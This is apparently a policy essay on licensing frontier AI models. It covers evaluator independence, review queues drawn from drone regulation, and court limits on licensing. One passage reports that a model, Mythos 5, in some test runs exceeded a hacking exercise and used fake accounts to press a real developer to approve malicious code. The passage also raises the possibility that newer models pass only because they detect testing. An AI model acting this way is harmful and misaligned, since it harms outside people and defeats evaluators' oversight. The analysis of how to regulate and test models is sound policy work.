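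Outside assessors are less attached to the product, but they usually depend on the developer for money or access. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that METR is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably force METR to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't remove its supervisors.

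The terms have since improved. In October Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools as its own risk team has, and it can no longer veto publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. It kept the right to redact confidential information and used it heavily the following month. Anthropic still chose these terms itself, but a law could set them for every developer.

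The White House accord provides for outside auditors but does not define who is qualified or what independence means. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could both meet this commitment with assessments of very different quality. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties, published methods and independent checks on the assessors' work. Her company sells such assessments and would gain from the rules she proposes, but the accord does lack these definitions.

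Disclosure does not remove an assessor's incentive to please the developer that hires it. A regulator could do more by charging every applicant a fee and assigning an assessor from an accredited list, so that the developer neither chooses the assessor nor decides whether to hire it again. The regulator could also require assessors to visit developers unannounced, as the EU required notified bodies to do with makers of medical devices after the PIP scandal.

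Government testers do not depend on the developer's fees, but the government may be the developer's customer or, as with Anthropic in June 2026, its opponent in court. Officials also tend to get more blame for an accident than for a delay, which makes them cautious. Government testers come from the same small group of experts as everyone else in the field. Two contributors to *Trust but Verify* have since moved to Anthropic and OpenAI, and another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services. A waiting period before testers can join a company they have examined would help, though it would make testing jobs harder to fill.

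Even good government testers may have little influence on the decision. By Anthropic's account, CAISI's researchers thought well of the Fable 5 safeguards that the Commerce Department treated as inadequate. The law could require the testers to record their finding separately, and require any official who departs from it to give reasons. A court or a congressional committee could then see whether the problem lay in the evidence or in the decision.

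### Two reviewers and one file

One way to judge a proposed standard is to ask whether two competent reviewers, working separately from the same file, would reach the same answer. Recent AI reviews give some idea of how often they would, although one party in each was the developer.

Developers and outside reviewers often agree on the verdict but not on whether the developer's documentation supports it. In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research as very low. METR agreed with the rating in May, but only because it had other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's documentation alone.

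A numerical limit does not settle whether a model meets the standard if the measurement is uncertain. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But in the private version of the report, its central estimate was just under two, and it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

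A difference of 0.03 means nothing when the evidence is this open to interpretation. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible readings. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't repeat the assessment.

Reviewers can also agree on what a model did and disagree about why. Britain's AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had internet access and ran without the safeguards that Fable 5 has. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. It used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious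 code.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested. The two disagree about whether newer models behaved better because their training had improved or because they detected that they were being tested. A licensing agency would need to know which, since improved training is a reason to approve the newer models, while detection is a reason not to trust the test.

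Nine runs in 43 is also frequent enough for a small test to detect. If a model misbehaved once in 1,000 runs, a test of 43 runs would miss it about 96% of the time. An agency that wanted to be 95% sure that the true rate was below one in 1,000 would need about 3,000 runs without a failure, and would still have to assume that the model behaves the same way in use as it did in testing.

Two reviewers could probably agree on whether a filter blocks 99% of an agreed set of harmful requests, or whether a developer has fixed a named flaw, but they would be much less likely to agree on whether a model is "safe enough to release". A drafter could make the narrow requirements pass-or-fail and openly leave the rest to the judgement of a named official, who must give written reasons. Before the duty takes effect, the agency could give several sample files to two separate teams and rewrite any requirement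 on which they disagree. It should also check that the agreed requirements measure the danger, because reviewers can agree on something irrelevant to safety, as chemists in 1937 could have agreed on the medicine's flavour.

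## Matching the workload to the staff: drones and review queues

A clear standard does little for an applicant if reviewers don't have time to apply it. While a company waits for review, an approval rule is effectively a ban. A longer queue gives more companies a reason to want the rule repealed. Regulators in the United States and India both struggled with case-by-case permission for small drones, which are much easier to examine than AI models.

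### Section 333 exemptions

Until 2014 American businesses had almost no legal way to fly drones. The law required an airworthiness certificate for commercial aircraft, and the FAA had no standards for certifying a small drone. In section 333 of a 2012 aviation law, Congress let the agency exempt low-risk drones from the certificate while it wrote general rules. The FAA began granting exemptions in September 2014, but each film crew or crop surveyor had to petition for its own.

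Some of the FAA's early drone reviews took as long as 215 days, according to *FAA Lacks a Risk-Based Oversight Process for Civil Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), an audit by the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General. In March 2015 the FAA granted 34 exemptions. By August it had received more than 2,200 petitions, according to Roll Call's *FAA Exemptions Prove American Industries Want to Fly UAS* (2015). At 34 a month, granting them all would have taken more than five years.

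The FAA sped up its reviews by examining petitions less closely. It used a template to quickly approve petitions that closely resembled ones it had already granted, such as those for daytime flights below 400 feet, within the pilot's sight and away from people and airports. Contractors used a checklist to confirm that each petition was complete, and FAA staff gave it a final look. In May 2015 the agency granted 314 exemptions, nine times as many as in March. It also stopped requiring a separate airspace authorisation before each low flight away from airports, as Mondaq's *FAA streamlines section 333 exemption process for commercial UAS operations* explains. For a while it met its target of deciding within 120 days, until applications rose further and slowed it down again. FAA's *Section 333 Authorizations Granted* lists 5,541 approvals in all.

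The auditors found that the FAA did not check, before or after approval, whether operators could meet the conditions of their exemptions. Some operators flew without the required pilot's licence, and others did not understand that they were not allowed to fly at night. The FAA recorded only a mailing address for each operator, often the address of the lawyer who had filed the petition. One operator flew in 12 places across six states in one month. One FAA office received reports that another operator was regularly flying at night, but did not pass them to local inspectors until four months later, when a complaint prompted one of the inspectors to ask.

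The queue also gave the industry an argument for a general rule. The Roll Call commentary treated the number of petitions as proof of a large waiting market and urged Washington to finish the rule. This pressure may have hurried the FAA, but Congress had already ordered a rule in 2012, and the FAA published its proposal in February 2015, before it sped up the exemptions.

### Part 107 and the flights it left out

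The general rule, Part 107, took effect on 29 August 2016. Anyone who stayed within its limits could fly a drone commercially without asking the FAA to approve the business or the aircraft. The FAA's *Operation and Certification of Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2016), which contains the rule and the agency's reasons for it, estimated that qualifying as a pilot would cost about $150.

| Subject | Section 333 exemption | Part 107 |
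|---|---|---|
| Permission to operate | Individual petition | None within the rule's limits |
| Pilot | Licence for crewed aircraft | Knowledge test and security check, or an existing pilot's licence with a short online course |
| Registration of the drone | Required | Required |
| Weight | Set in each exemption | Under 55 pounds (25 kilograms) |
| Altitude | 200 feet under the blanket authorisation, 400 feet from March 2016 | 400 feet, or higher close to a structure |
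| Distance | Within sight | Within sight |
| Near airports | Separate authorisation | Permission from air traffic control in controlled airspace |

Most of the duties survived in some form, and the pilot test, registration and limits on weight and altitude still apply ten years later. (The 2017 court ruling against drone registration concerned only hobbyists.) The main requirement to disappear was individual approval of each operator. More than 5,000 people took the new test in its first 15 days (McNabb, 2016), nearly as many as the number of operators the FAA had approved in two years. A test scales better than a petition because a computer can mark it and every candidate faces the same questions.

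Part 107 also let the FAA waive most of the rule's limits for an operator who could show that an unusual flight would be safe. This preserved a smaller version of the old queue, and at first the FAA rejected most applications. According to early figures from Data Privacy and Security Insider, the agency approved 36 waivers and rejected 71, and it approved 81 requests to use airspace near airports and rejected 854.

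Two years later the FAA was still refusing 73% of requests for waivers of its operating limits, such as those for flights over people or beyond the pilot's sight. DOT Office of Inspector General's *Opportunities Exist for FAA To Strengthen Its Review and Oversight Processes* (2018) attributed this to the agency's difficulty getting enough information from applicants, handling the volume and explaining refusals. Requests for airspace near airports had also piled up. The auditors warned that slow answers could lead more operators to fly without permission, which is easy to do with a drone. An AI company facing slow approvals could not launch a public product unnoticed, but it could keep a model for internal use or release it first in another country.

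The FAA gradually took the most common requests out of the review queue. From 2018 it let approved apps automatically grant many airspace permissions, up to heights it had marked on maps. In 2021 it allowed routine night flights for pilots who had done updated training and fitted their drones with warning lights.

A general rule has been much harder to write for flights beyond the pilot's sight, which delivery companies and pipeline inspectors want most. These flights still needed individual waivers in August 2026, according to CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight*. The FAA proposed a rule for them, Part 108, in August 2025. The proposal ran to more than 700 pages and drew over 3,000 comments, according to DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025). The agency missed the deadline of 1 February 2026 that President Trump had set for finishing the rule. DroneXL (2026) attributes the delay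 to a dispute over which aircraft must give way. The proposal would in some circumstances require crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position to yield to drones, and the FAA reopened the comment period to get more comments on this.

The final rule has been with the White House office that reviews regulations since 10 July. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that it was still there on 3 December, four days before a deadline set by Congress. Hiring more examiners would not have settled which aircraft must give way to which. General permissions remove routine work fairly quickly, but they leave the cases people disagree about.

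### India's drone rules of 2021

India replaced its drone rules after five months. Under the rules of March 2021, operators needed permission for every flight, faced a lot of paperwork and had few zones where they could fly freely. The government decided to repeal the rules in response to complaints from start-ups, academics and users, according to Vikaspedia's *requirements for operation of civil remotely piloted aircraft*, a page on an Indian government information site.

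The new Drone Rules of 25 August 2021 abolished at least 12 kinds of approval, including the operator permit, the import clearance and the authorisation of research organisations. Ministry of Civil Aviation's *The Drone Rules, 2021* (2022) gives the figures:

| | March 2021 rules | August 2021 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Forms | 25 | 5 |
| Types of fee | 72 | 4 |
| Fee for a pilot's licence, large drone | 3,000 rupees | 100 rupees |
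| Distance from an airport within which a drone may need air traffic control's permission | 45 km | 12 km |
| Heaviest drone covered | 300 kg | 500 kg |

Reducing the radius from 45 km to 12 km cut the area around each airport to about a fourteenth, which left officials with far fewer flights to decide on. The ministry divided the country's airspace into green, yellow and red zones and put the map online. Operators need no permission to fly up to 400 feet in a green zone, and these zones cover about 90% of the airspace, according to the government's Press Information Bureau. Flights in a yellow zone need permission from air traffic control, and flights in a red zone need it from the central government.

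Operators must still register most drones. Since February 2022, pilots have generally needed a certificate from an authorised drone school instead of a government licence. Even in a green zone, a drone must conform to a type certificate, which is an approval of its design, according to a parliamentary answer from the Ministry of Civil Aviation (2024). The smallest drones and those built for research or recreation are exempt. The Quality Council of India or another authorised body does the testing, so the aviation authority does not need its own laboratory.

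India's case is weaker evidence about queues than the American one because the reported complaints were about the burden on each operator, not about unanswered applications. The government also wanted India to become a global drone hub by 2030, and a month after issuing the new rules it announced subsidies of 1.2 billion rupees over three years for drone makers. With that goal, the ministry might have cut the paperwork even if its staff had been answering every application on time.

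### The arithmetic of a review queue

A drafter can estimate a review queue before it forms. Suppose an agency expects 30 AI models a year and each takes 12 staff-weeks to review. That is 360 staff-weeks of work. Eight reviewers who each work 44 weeks a year supply 352. The agency is eight staff-weeks short, less than the time needed to review one model, and might reasonably think it has hired enough people.

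If submissions double to 60, the work rises to 720 staff-weeks, but the same eight people still finish only about 29 reviews. About 31 models are left waiting at the end of the year. A company that applies then will wait more than a year, by which time its competitors may have released something better. If nothing changes, about 61 models will be waiting after two years. To keep up with 60 submissions a year, the agency would need 17 reviewers. It would need them before the queue formed, because people hired later would also have to clear the backlog.

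Even an agency with enough staff on average can have long queues, because companies don't submit models at even intervals. If models arrive at random and the whole team reviews one at a time, the standard formula for the average wait before a review starts is s × ρ / (2(1 − ρ)), where s is the time the team needs for one review and ρ is the share of its working time spent on reviews. With nine reviewers and 30 models, s is 1.33 weeks and ρ is 91%, so the average wait is almost seven working weeks. A tenth reviewer cuts it to less than three. The shorter wait depends on having some spare capacity, though a finance ministry might see the tenth reviewer as unnecessary.

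Deadlines make uneven arrivals more dangerous. In 30 days, eight reviewers can do about 34 staff-weeks of work, enough for two full reviews and most of a third. Five models arriving in the same week need 60 staff-weeks. The agency can give each model a little over half the planned review, or it can review two or three properly and leave the others. Under a deemed-approval clause, any models it leaves go on sale unreviewed. Without such a clause, the last developer waits seven and a half weeks for an answer despite the deadline.

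Competitors launch at similar times. In early June 2026 the US government had both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 to examine. The Congressional Research Service warned that the 30-day window in President Trump's June order could leave gaps if it was too short to identify the risks.

### What CAISI could handle

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the obvious candidate to do such reviews. The administration now calls it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Congress gave its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), $1.85 billion for the 2026 fiscal year, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). A government technology fund lent it another $10 million over two years, so it had about $15 million to spend in 2026.

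IFP, a think tank that wants CAISI to grow, estimates that a technical employee costs the government about $350,000 a year in total. With IFP's allowances for overhead, contractors and computing, $15 million pays for about 33 people. This rough estimate of the centre's size fits other descriptions. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026) calls the centre "tiny", and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the centre's British counterpart has more than three times the staff and almost six times the funding.

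Anthropic and OpenAI alone released at least four frontier models or model families in the first half of 2026: Mythos, GPT-5.5, the pair of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and GPT-5.6. Kumar and Manning forecast 14 to 16 very large new models a year, which is a reasonable starting estimate for all developers combined. If each review took 12 staff-weeks, 15 models would occupy about four full-time reviewers, which CAISI could easily manage.

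The 12 weeks are the weak part of this calculation. IFP points out that besides running a benchmark, testers must read hundreds of pages of a model's reasoning to see whether it failed because the task was too hard or because the test was faulty. If a review thorough enough to support a refusal took 60 staff-weeks, or ten people for six weeks, the same 15 models would need about 20 reviewers. That would be well over half of CAISI's estimated staff, who also write standards, test Chinese models and advise other agencies. Whether CAISI is big enough to license frontier models therefore depends more on how thorough each review is than on how many models companies release.

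CAISI may get more money, but how much is uncertain. The White House requested $27 million for it for the 2027 fiscal year. IFP thinks a minimal version of the centre needs about that much, and that doing everything the administration has asked of it would cost $84 million. According to Transformer, an unintroduced House bill would authorise $100 million, but a budget rule limited a more modest bill to $20 million. FedScoop reported that Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources".

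Jake Taylor, who set up the centre and now runs an AI company, argues that the capacity to check AI systems is not keeping pace with their abilities (Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*). He wants public, standardised testing tools, which would help with the repetitive part of a review. IFP expects that a good set of tests, once built, could last for years, but the models in the previous section outgrew some of their tests much faster.

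Money would not solve all of CAISI's problems. Transformer reports that the White House removed CAISI's newly chosen head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days in April and that the administration stopped CAISI from publishing assessments in June. It still had no permanent leader in November. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that by then officials had asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Good engineers have other job offers, and few will choose an agency whose findings go unpublished and may not affect the decision.

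It is not clear that a shortage of reviewers caused the delays of June 2026. Saif Khan, a former Biden adviser, complained that the administration had hired no experts in advance, resulting in an "almost complete moratorium on new releases" (PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026)). But both companies' models were on general sale within weeks, and Transformer attributes the decisions mainly to a struggle for influence among the president's advisers, with CAISI playing a marginal role. Under a formal licensing scheme, every release would have to wait for a CAISI review, and only then would CAISI's size become the main limit.

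### Shortening the queue

Hiring more reviewers is the most direct remedy, and industry fees can pay for them, but qualified people are scarce. The alternatives reduce the work or move it elsewhere, and each gives up some safety or speed.

A general permission, like Part 107 or India's green zones, saves the most work because the agency makes one decision for thousands of cases. The drawback is that nobody reviews each case, so the agency has to know beforehand which cases are routine. The FAA drew on its experience with exemptions when it wrote Part 107, and it had granted thousands by August 2016. An AI regulator would start with a handful of models, each designed to do something its predecessor could not. It could still give general permission for minor updates to an approved model if the updated model stays below agreed scores on dangerous tasks. A developer might then split a big improvement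 into small updates, so the scores should be compared with those of the last version the agency reviewed in full.

Risk tiers let the agency spend more of its time on the riskiest models. In the illustration above, suppose two-thirds of the 60 models need only a two-week check and the rest get the full 12. The workload falls from 720 staff-weeks to 320, which eight reviewers can handle. But someone has to sort the models before anyone has examined them closely, and every developer will argue for the lighter check. A dangerous model placed in the wrong tier gets two weeks of review instead of 12. The strict tier may also become a dead end, as it did for drone operators who wanted to fly their drones out of sight.

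Outside reviewers can add capacity faster than a government can hire. In October 2026 the AI company Scale published a test of models' chemistry abilities, produced through a partnership with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). The House bill that would authorise $100 million would also have the centre license private organisations to audit models. The agency still has to check the outside reviewers' work. If reading a report properly takes three staff-weeks, 60 reports take 180 staff-weeks, half of what the agency would have spent reviewing 30 models itself. Cutting that time further would repeat the FAA's mistake of 2015, when nobody verified the information on forms that contractors had checked for completeness.

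Deadlines cost the government nothing to write, which is probably why legislators like them. But they add no reviewers, and an agency short of time can meet a deadline by refusing more applications or reading them less carefully. A drafter who wants a deadline could allow the agency a single extension with written reasons, and require it to publish every month how many models are waiting and for how long. Congress would then see a backlog while it was still small enough to fix by funding a few more reviewers. There also needs to be a consequence if the agency misses the deadline. Congress told the FAA to propose its rule for drone flights beyond the pilot's sight by September 2024, and the agency proposed it 11 months late.

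## Writing procedures that survive in court

American courts can strike down a licensing scheme that restricts speech if it lacks a firm deadline for decisions. Such a scheme is a prior restraint, which the First Amendment makes very hard to justify. Punishment for speech comes after the public has heard it, but when a censor refuses permission, often only the applicant knows what was withheld.

Courts have not settled whether a licence for an AI model would count as a prior restraint. Drafters who assume it might can include safeguards that courts have already accepted, most of which would improve the scheme anyway.

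### *Freedman v. Maryland*

Ronald Freedman showed a film at his Baltimore cinema without first submitting it to Maryland's board of censors. The state admitted that the board would have approved the film but convicted him anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction because a refusal could have kept a film off the screen for months while its owner challenged it in court.

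The Court allowed film licensing but held that a censor must, within a short fixed period, either grant the licence or go to court to stop the film. The censor must prove its case there, and the court must decide promptly. Related cases limit officials' discretion. In 1988, for example, the Court struck down an Ohio city's rule that let the mayor decide, with no real criteria, who could put newspaper racks on public property.

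After losing in court, Maryland rewrote its law with short deadlines and kept licensing films until 1981, so a licensing scheme can survive a court defeat if the government fixes the procedure.

*Freedman* also suggests a middle way between deemed approval and a deadline that officials can ignore. An AI agency that ran out of time could ask a judge for an extension, and the model would stay off the market only if the judge agreed.

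In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), a case about rallies in parks, the Supreme Court held that a permit system does not need *Freedman*'s procedures if it does not depend on the content of speech. Officials must still follow clear standards, and applicants must be able to challenge a refusal in court. A government defending an AI licence would argue that *Thomas* applies.

### The encryption cases

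As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. He wanted to publish the code, a paper on the method and instructions in plain English. The State Department, which then licensed encryption exports as munitions, told him he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995. A trial judge ruled for him in 1996, and again in 1997 after the government moved licensing to the Commerce Department. Under Commerce's rules, posting encryption code on the internet generally counted as exporting it, so an export licence was in effect a licence to publish.

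The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld the ruling by two votes to one on 6 May 1999. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher first had to decide whether source code was expression. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, before other software translates it into instructions a machine can run. Fletcher found that cryptographers use it to explain their ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. The government replied that code also controls a computer. Fletcher answered that this could not remove its protection, because computers would soon obey spoken commands too, and that would not give the government the power to license speech.

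Fletcher found three defects in the rules:

- They applied directly to scientific expression, and some cryptographers were already censoring themselves to avoid trouble with later applications.
- Officials had almost unlimited discretion. They decided case by case whether an export was "consistent with U.S. national security and foreign policy interests".
- The procedure lacked *Freedman*'s safeguards. Officials had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the president, but the president had no deadline. Internal appeals only had to finish "within a reasonable time", and no court could review the final decision.

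She stressed that the ruling was narrow and that much software is not expressive at all.

Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He thought encryption code was mainly a tool for building an encryption machine, and that most people who received it wanted to use it rather than read it. He thought Bernstein might have a good claim about his own academic work, but that this did not entitle him to have the rules struck down for everyone. The third judge, Myron Bright, joined Fletcher but saw merit in Nelson's argument and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

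In September 1999 the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger panel and withdrew Judge Fletcher's opinion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. The government then loosened the rules, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back without rehearing it. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 the trial judge ruled that he no longer had standing to sue. Because the opinion was withdrawn, no court has to follow Fletcher's reasoning, though lawyers can still borrow it.

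Philip Karn, an engineer, asked the State Department for permission to export a cryptography textbook and a disk containing the code printed in it. The department allowed the book but not the disk. In 1996 a federal judge in Washington assumed that the code was speech but still ruled against Karn, because the government was trying to stop foreigners from using the encryption, regardless of the ideas the code expressed. An appeals court sent the case back in 1997, after licensing had moved to the Commerce Department, and the ruling never became binding precedent.

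Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs online for his course on computers and the law. He lost his court case in 1998 before a judge who called encryption code "inherently functional". In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit reversed the decision, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It added that the government may have more room to regulate what code does. The opinion still binds federal courts in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

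Classifying code as speech therefore does not settle a case. The judge in Karn's case applied a test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card in protest. Under that test, the government may restrict expressive conduct to serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas, as long as it restricts no more speech than necessary. Governments often win under *O'Brien* but seldom win once a court has found a prior restraint.

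### Which parts of an AI model are speech

Algorithms have the best claim to protection. Researchers publish papers and training code so that others can read, criticise and improve them, as Bernstein wanted to do. A court would probably reject a rule requiring a licence to publish a new training method.

The claim is weaker for weights than for source code. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as text, and a computer needs them to run the model. They therefore resemble a machine-readable program more than source code, and Fletcher relied heavily on the fact that people read source code. But researchers study weights to learn how a model works, and a developer who posts them for anyone to download is publishing something. A licence for open-weight models would therefore probably face a stronger challenge than one for closed models.

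A chatbot's outputs look more like ordinary speech, but it is unclear whose speech they are. The model has no constitutional rights, but its developer can argue that training it to give some answers and refuse others resembles editing a newspaper, and users can claim a right to receive information. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, hearing a suit over a teenager's suicide, said she was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as speech, though she allowed the company to invoke its users' rights. The free-speech claim is much weaker when the output is an action, such as breaking into a network.

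A customer who uses a model remotely receives neither code nor weights, so the encryption cases offer the developer only limited help. The developer would have to base a First Amendment claim mainly on the model's outputs and the users' rights. That claim could still be serious, because shutting down a popular model stops people from using it for politics or journalism as well as hacking. Fletcher held that losing a foreign audience burdens the American speaker. If she was right, an order that covered only foreigners would still be subject to the First Amendment.

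### Could a statutory licence stand?

Mark and Scher think a statutory approval scheme could survive in court if Congress drafted it carefully. On this view, Congress would be licensing a model's dangerous abilities and would have the same reason to act even if the model expressed no ideas. The *O'Brien* test would then apply, and preventing a mass-casualty attack would easily count as an important interest.

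The best argument against licensing is that examiners would refuse licences because of the information in a model's answers. To find out whether a model could help someone make a pathogen, they would ask it questions and read the answers. A rule that depends on what words convey is content-based, and the Supreme Court upholds such a rule only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A developer could argue that licensing is too broad because a filter would block the dangerous answers without keeping the whole model off the market. The Court has also resisted prior restraints that the government sought on national security grounds. In 1971 it refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War.

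Whether a licensing rule survives in court would probably depend on its grounds for refusing a model. A court could see a rule limited to named abilities, such as breaking into computers without human help, as regulation of a tool. A rule that let officials refuse a model because it might spread misinformation would almost certainly fail. Instructions for making weapons fall between these cases, and they are among the main reasons people want licensing.

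### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

A government with the power to refuse approval must still show that it used that power properly. Courts usually judge this from the administrative record, the file of evidence and reasons that officials had before them when they decided. They generally disregard better reasons that government lawyers offer later.

Anthropic's lawsuit against the Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, shows what can happen when an agency has little on record to support its decision. In this procurement dispute, the department wanted Claude for "all lawful uses", and the company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Nobody asked the court whether the government may require approval before a company releases a model.

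The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin issued on 27 August, deals with three government actions. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. About an hour later Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, announced that he was having the company designated a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do business with it. On 3 March he made the designation formal under a 2010 law meant to protect sensitive military systems from sabotage.

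Lin called the record "slim". The government gave its whole rationale in a four-page memorandum dated 2 March, one business day after Hegseth announced the result. The government mainly feared that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It abandoned that claim in court, where neither side disputed that Anthropic cannot reach a model once it is running on the department's systems. Its remaining reason was that officials no longer trusted Anthropic, partly because of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

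The department had also broken its own rules, which required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The memorandum came instead from Emil Michael, the official negotiating the contract with Anthropic. Hegseth had to tell Congress which milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but he sent six identical letters that discussed none.

On retaliation, Lin found that Anthropic's public criticism was a substantial reason for the three actions. The government then had to show that it would have taken them even if the company had kept quiet, and it could not. The government had accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and given the company a top-secret clearance. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had punished protected speech,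 denied Anthropic notice and a chance to respond, and acted arbitrarily. She rejected a separate claim about the limits of the president's powers, and she left the department free to buy AI elsewhere.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Joel Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military supplier creates by reserving control over lawful uses. That uncertainty is a good reason not to buy Claude, but a poor reason to tell contractors not to use it in non-military work.

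Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The government had already appealed Lin's preliminary order in March, but both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a parallel case. In that case, Anthropic was challenging a second designation, made under a 2018 supply-chain law.

Anthropic lost the parallel case on 25 September, by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view of the risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). Anthropic asked the full court for a rehearing on 13 October, and the case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because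 it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The two rulings concern different statutes, so the second did not overturn the first. But they make it hard to predict how much evidence a court will demand from an agency that refuses to license a model.

### National security and urgent orders

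Judges defer a good deal to officials on national security because officials have more information and expertise, and because mistakes can cost lives. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao, who later voted for the government, called AI "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. On that reasoning, the less anyone understands a model, the more freedom officials have to restrict it. Such deference would help a licensing agency defend a refusal, but it would help just as much if the agency's real motive were political.

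Courts limit their deference to the government, especially on procedure. President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell its wind farms near a Navy site. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and given it a chance to respond. The same court ruled similarly in August 2026 for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors that the Pentagon had listed as a Chinese military company. The court left Hesai on the list while the Pentagon corrected its procedure, so the ruling did the government little harm.

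The government can act before giving notice when it shows a specific need for speed, for instance when a suspected terrorist group would move its money if warned. A dangerous flaw in a model already on sale could qualify too. Lin found no such urgency, and the government had filed its entire record publicly, so secrecy could not explain the lack of notice either.

Export-control law gives companies less protection because it exempts licensing decisions from the Administrative Procedure Act's provisions on court review. If Anthropic had sued over Commerce Secretary Lutnick's June 2026 letter, it could not have relied on the rule against arbitrary decisions that helped it in its case before Judge Lin. It would have had to argue that the Commerce Department had violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers.

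Urgent orders are also hard to challenge because they may end before a court can rule, as the Legion suit showed. Making expiry and court review automatic would help. Federal judges already work under such a time limit when they issue an order without hearing the other side. The order normally lapses after 14 days, and the judge can extend it once for the same period without that side's consent.

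Under a 14-day limit, Lutnick's letter would have expired on 26 June unless the department had taken its evidence to a judge, who could have read classified material in private. If a model was still dangerous when an order was due to expire, the judge could extend the order, but the department would have to explain what had changed and what the developer still had to fix.

### Clauses for the drafter

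These cases suggest the following clauses for a licensing statute:

- The statute names the abilities that can justify a refusal. In *Bernstein*, officials could refuse any export that they thought contrary to national security or foreign policy.
- Every referral and internal appeal counts towards one deadline. The encryption rules had a 90-day limit that officials could escape by sending the file to the president.
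- When the deadline arrives, the agency must approve the model or ask a court for more time, and it bears the burden of proof, as in *Freedman*.
- A refused applicant can go straight to a named court, which has its own deadline. The 2018 supply-chain law gives an excluded company 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, according to Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. Anthropic filed on 9 March and waited 200 days for a ruling, even though the court had sped up the case.
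- Papers and training code need no licence. *Junger* makes them the likeliest part of a scheme to fall.
- Before a refusal, the applicant receives the unclassified evidence and has time to answer it, as *Ralls* and *Hesai* require when the government has no specific need for speed.
- Officials complete the file, including any milder measures they considered, before anyone announces a decision. Nobody who is negotiating a contract with the developer may write the risk assessment. Both clauses come from *Anthropic*.
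- The agency may not count a developer's public criticism against it. The First Amendment already forbids this, but after *Anthropic* a drafter has reason to write it down, so that an official who is told to punish a company can point to the statute.
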